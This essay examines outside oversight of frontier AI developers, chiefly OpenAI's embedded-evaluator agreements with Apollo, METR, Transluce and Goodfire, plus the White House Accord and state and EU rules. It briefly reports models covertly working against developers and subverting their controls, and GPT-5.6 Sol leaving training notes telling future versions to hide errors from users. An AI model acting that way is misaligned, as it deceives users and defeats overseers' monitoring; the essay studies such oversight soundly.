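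Tests of a finished model also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that these tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The tests also reveal little about the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs. Apollo wants deeper access for itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack did involve models still in testing.

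Assessors also have to keep their tests secret, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This makes the score more trustworthy, but the assessor learns nothing more about how Google reviews its models.

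### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to internal material. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the access an employee would have. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

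| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Findings, after redactions |
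| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests and their results, and safety case documents | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. There is good reason to look at training, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised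 its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not because the material looks bad. It also chooses the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. The limits described earlier, on publishing staff conversations and confidential evidence, also apply. Apollo's main protection is the right to explain these limits in public, a right that the 2025 contract terms didn't guarantee.

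Transluce has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

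Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it tested a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, the public would not see the findings. The directors would, because the Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. These arrangements partly solve the problem that directors can only ask for reports they know about, because at least one assessment will reach them without passing through management.

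None of the four has announced a power to stop a training run or a launch. Their decision right is to advise, and publication gives that advice some force. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which slows the process. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that reviewers had too little time, because that wouldn't help a hacker.

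### Comparing the terms with the pledge

The agreements don't provide what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee.

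Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. His former colleague Mikita Balesni said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point.

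The work is also narrower than assessors wanted. METR had proposed a broad survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave and asked to study internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work is "less expansive". It has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring, but the two haven't settled the details. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks the partners are credible, but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. For a director or regulator, this is the most serious gap, because the agreements leave out the review process itself.

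Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) By this standard hardly any private audit would count as independent, since companies normally negotiate the scope. But the magazine's complaint that each assessor got different terms is useful, because the differences make a missing permission harder to spot. An auditor can compare the four agreements and ask why one assessor may see something that another may not.

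OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI has decent reasons for some limits, since outsiders who could read all of Slack would see private conversations and trade secrets unrelated to safety. It could still give assessors access to the channels where staff discuss safety reviews.

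The agreements are an improvement on what came before. For the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a third researcher had six days on site over three visits, or 18 person-days. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend roughly 500 person-days.

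Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access needs the same comparison. Anthropic keeps it when named assessors have signed terms and started work, which a regulator can check by asking for the agreements, the list of systems the assessors can open and a record of any requests Anthropic turned down. Anthropic deserves credit for making the offer first, but a regulator can't tell from the offer alone whether anyone has examined the company's review process.

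### Depending on the company for access and fees

An assessor who depends on one company for most of its income has a reason to be lenient. If one developer pays $3 million of an assessor's $5 million budget, a harsh report could lead the developer to cancel the contract and cost the assessor 60% of its income. A three-year contract that the developer can't end early would reduce the pressure, at least until the contract is due for renewal.

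Assessors who refuse payment can still be under pressure, because they also need access. Transluce is unpaid, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment, and it hasn't finalised the details with OpenAI. OpenAI would then share how test results affect decisions to release a model, which someone judging the review process would want to know. So Transluce will be writing its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much it sees next time. Transluce may be frank anyway, and its promise to publish refused requests helps. A company that wants credit for independent assessment could reduce this pressure by agreeing the terms of the second round before it reads the first report.

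Unlike the others, Goodfire reports its findings mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do more than the others to make OpenAI's models safer, because it helps fix faults directly. But an auditor shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI's decisions.

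Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. This experience saves time, but Apollo may now have to judge methods it helped to develop or test. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Readers of Apollo's reports should look for an explanation of how the two organisations applied those rules to their earlier joint work.

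The choice of interviewees could matter more than money. Suppose an oversight team has 40 people, eight of whom know that the review board keeps postponing a question about teenagers. An assessor who interviews ten people picked at random has about a 92% chance of meeting at least one of the eight. If the company picks the ten, the assessor may meet none of them, even if nobody means to hide anything, because managers tend to choose senior people who explain things well. Letting assessors draw some names at random would cost the company almost nothing.

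### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

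OpenAI wrote that its embedded assessments "support our commitments" under the accord, in a post quoted by ITPro. This is a weaker claim than saying that the four agreements fulfil those commitments. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they do, but notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord and not Altman's earlier, stronger promise. A company can keep a modest commitment and break a more ambitious one with the same agreement, so it matters which one it means when it says it has kept its promise.

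The accord could still be useful to a director. A chief executive who has signed it at the White House will find it awkward to tell the board that the company doesn't need an outside auditor. But if a company appoints an auditor and shows it almost nothing, a regulator can't use the accord to demand more access. The regulator would have to rely on some other law, for instance by arguing that the company had misled the public about its safety work.

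### What the law adds

Two of the sets of rules that OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet bear on review in different ways.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to "allocating appropriate resources", including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people who manage the most serious risks. They also commit to clear responsibilities at every level of the organisation and to a "healthy risk culture", in which staff can challenge decisions. Of the outside checks described here, the code comes closest to covering staff, authority and time. It is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act, which allows for fines.

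A requirement for "appropriate" resources is difficult to enforce. To show that 17 reviewers are too few, a regulator needs something to compare them with, such as the number of launches, their difficulty and the hours that past reviews took. If a company has never recorded these figures, both it and the regulator will find it hard to prove whether its resources are appropriate. The regulator can avoid this problem by asking for the records a year before it needs them.

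California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. OpenAI's framework, for example, says that the company "may solicit" outside input, a promise that seems hard to break.

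New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and the state's attorney general can sue. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit law's effect on review depends on who hires the auditor, whether the auditor may see staffing records and board minutes, who receives the full report, and whether the company must act on a bad result. An annual audit would also have come too late for Microsoft's ethics and society team, which the company dismantled within five months.

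### Whether outsiders would notice a weakened review

Most of these checks examine the company's models. A shrinking review team or a question the board keeps putting off would show up in other records, such as staff lists and minutes. The table shows what I think each check would be likely to catch.

| Check | A review team that loses half its staff | A safety question postponed for a year |
|---|---|---|
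| Tests before release | Unlikely, unless the model gets visibly worse | Unlikely |
| METR and Apollo at OpenAI | Only if it shows in the monitoring records or an employee mentions it | Only if it concerns the behaviour they are studying |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Perhaps, if the company's tests have become thin or out of date | Perhaps, if a safety case lists the question as open |
| White House Accord auditor | Depends on what the company lets the auditor see | Depends on what the company lets the auditor see |
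| EU code of practice | Yes, if the regulator compares staffing records over time | Perhaps, if the regulator asks for the board's decisions |

METR could study the invented chatbot company's model for months without learning that the board had discussed the question about 16-year-olds at three meetings, because the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the board's agenda. An assessor would need to see the agenda or talk to someone from the safety team. If that person wasn't on the approved list, the company would hear about the conversation before it got under way. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders, so few of its employees are likely to attempt such a conversation.

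An auditor with wider access might still miss the problem by checking only paperwork. If the audit tests whether all 24 launches in a year have a signed review form, the company can pass even if reviewers had five days for each launch in January and one day by December. The company may even respond to the audit by moving reviewers from testing to filling in forms. Such an audit would fit Meyer and Rowan's description of ceremonial inspection, because it leaves the work itself unexamined.

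People who favour audits respond that auditors should be given more access. The auditing organisation AVERI, which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits. The levels would at least let readers judge how far to trust an auditor's "pass", since a pass based on company documents and one based on months of internal access can look identical in a press release. Apollo Research similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

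More access helps only if the auditor examines the right things. The auditor could pick three launches at random instead of collecting 24 signed forms, and follow each launch from the first test to the release, recording who reviewed it, how many hours they had, what they asked for and what the company changed. The auditor could do the same with three safety questions from the board's log and three that reviewers raised in emails but that never reached the log. This takes longer per launch than collecting forms, but a company would find it much harder to prepare for because it wouldn't know which launches the auditor would choose.
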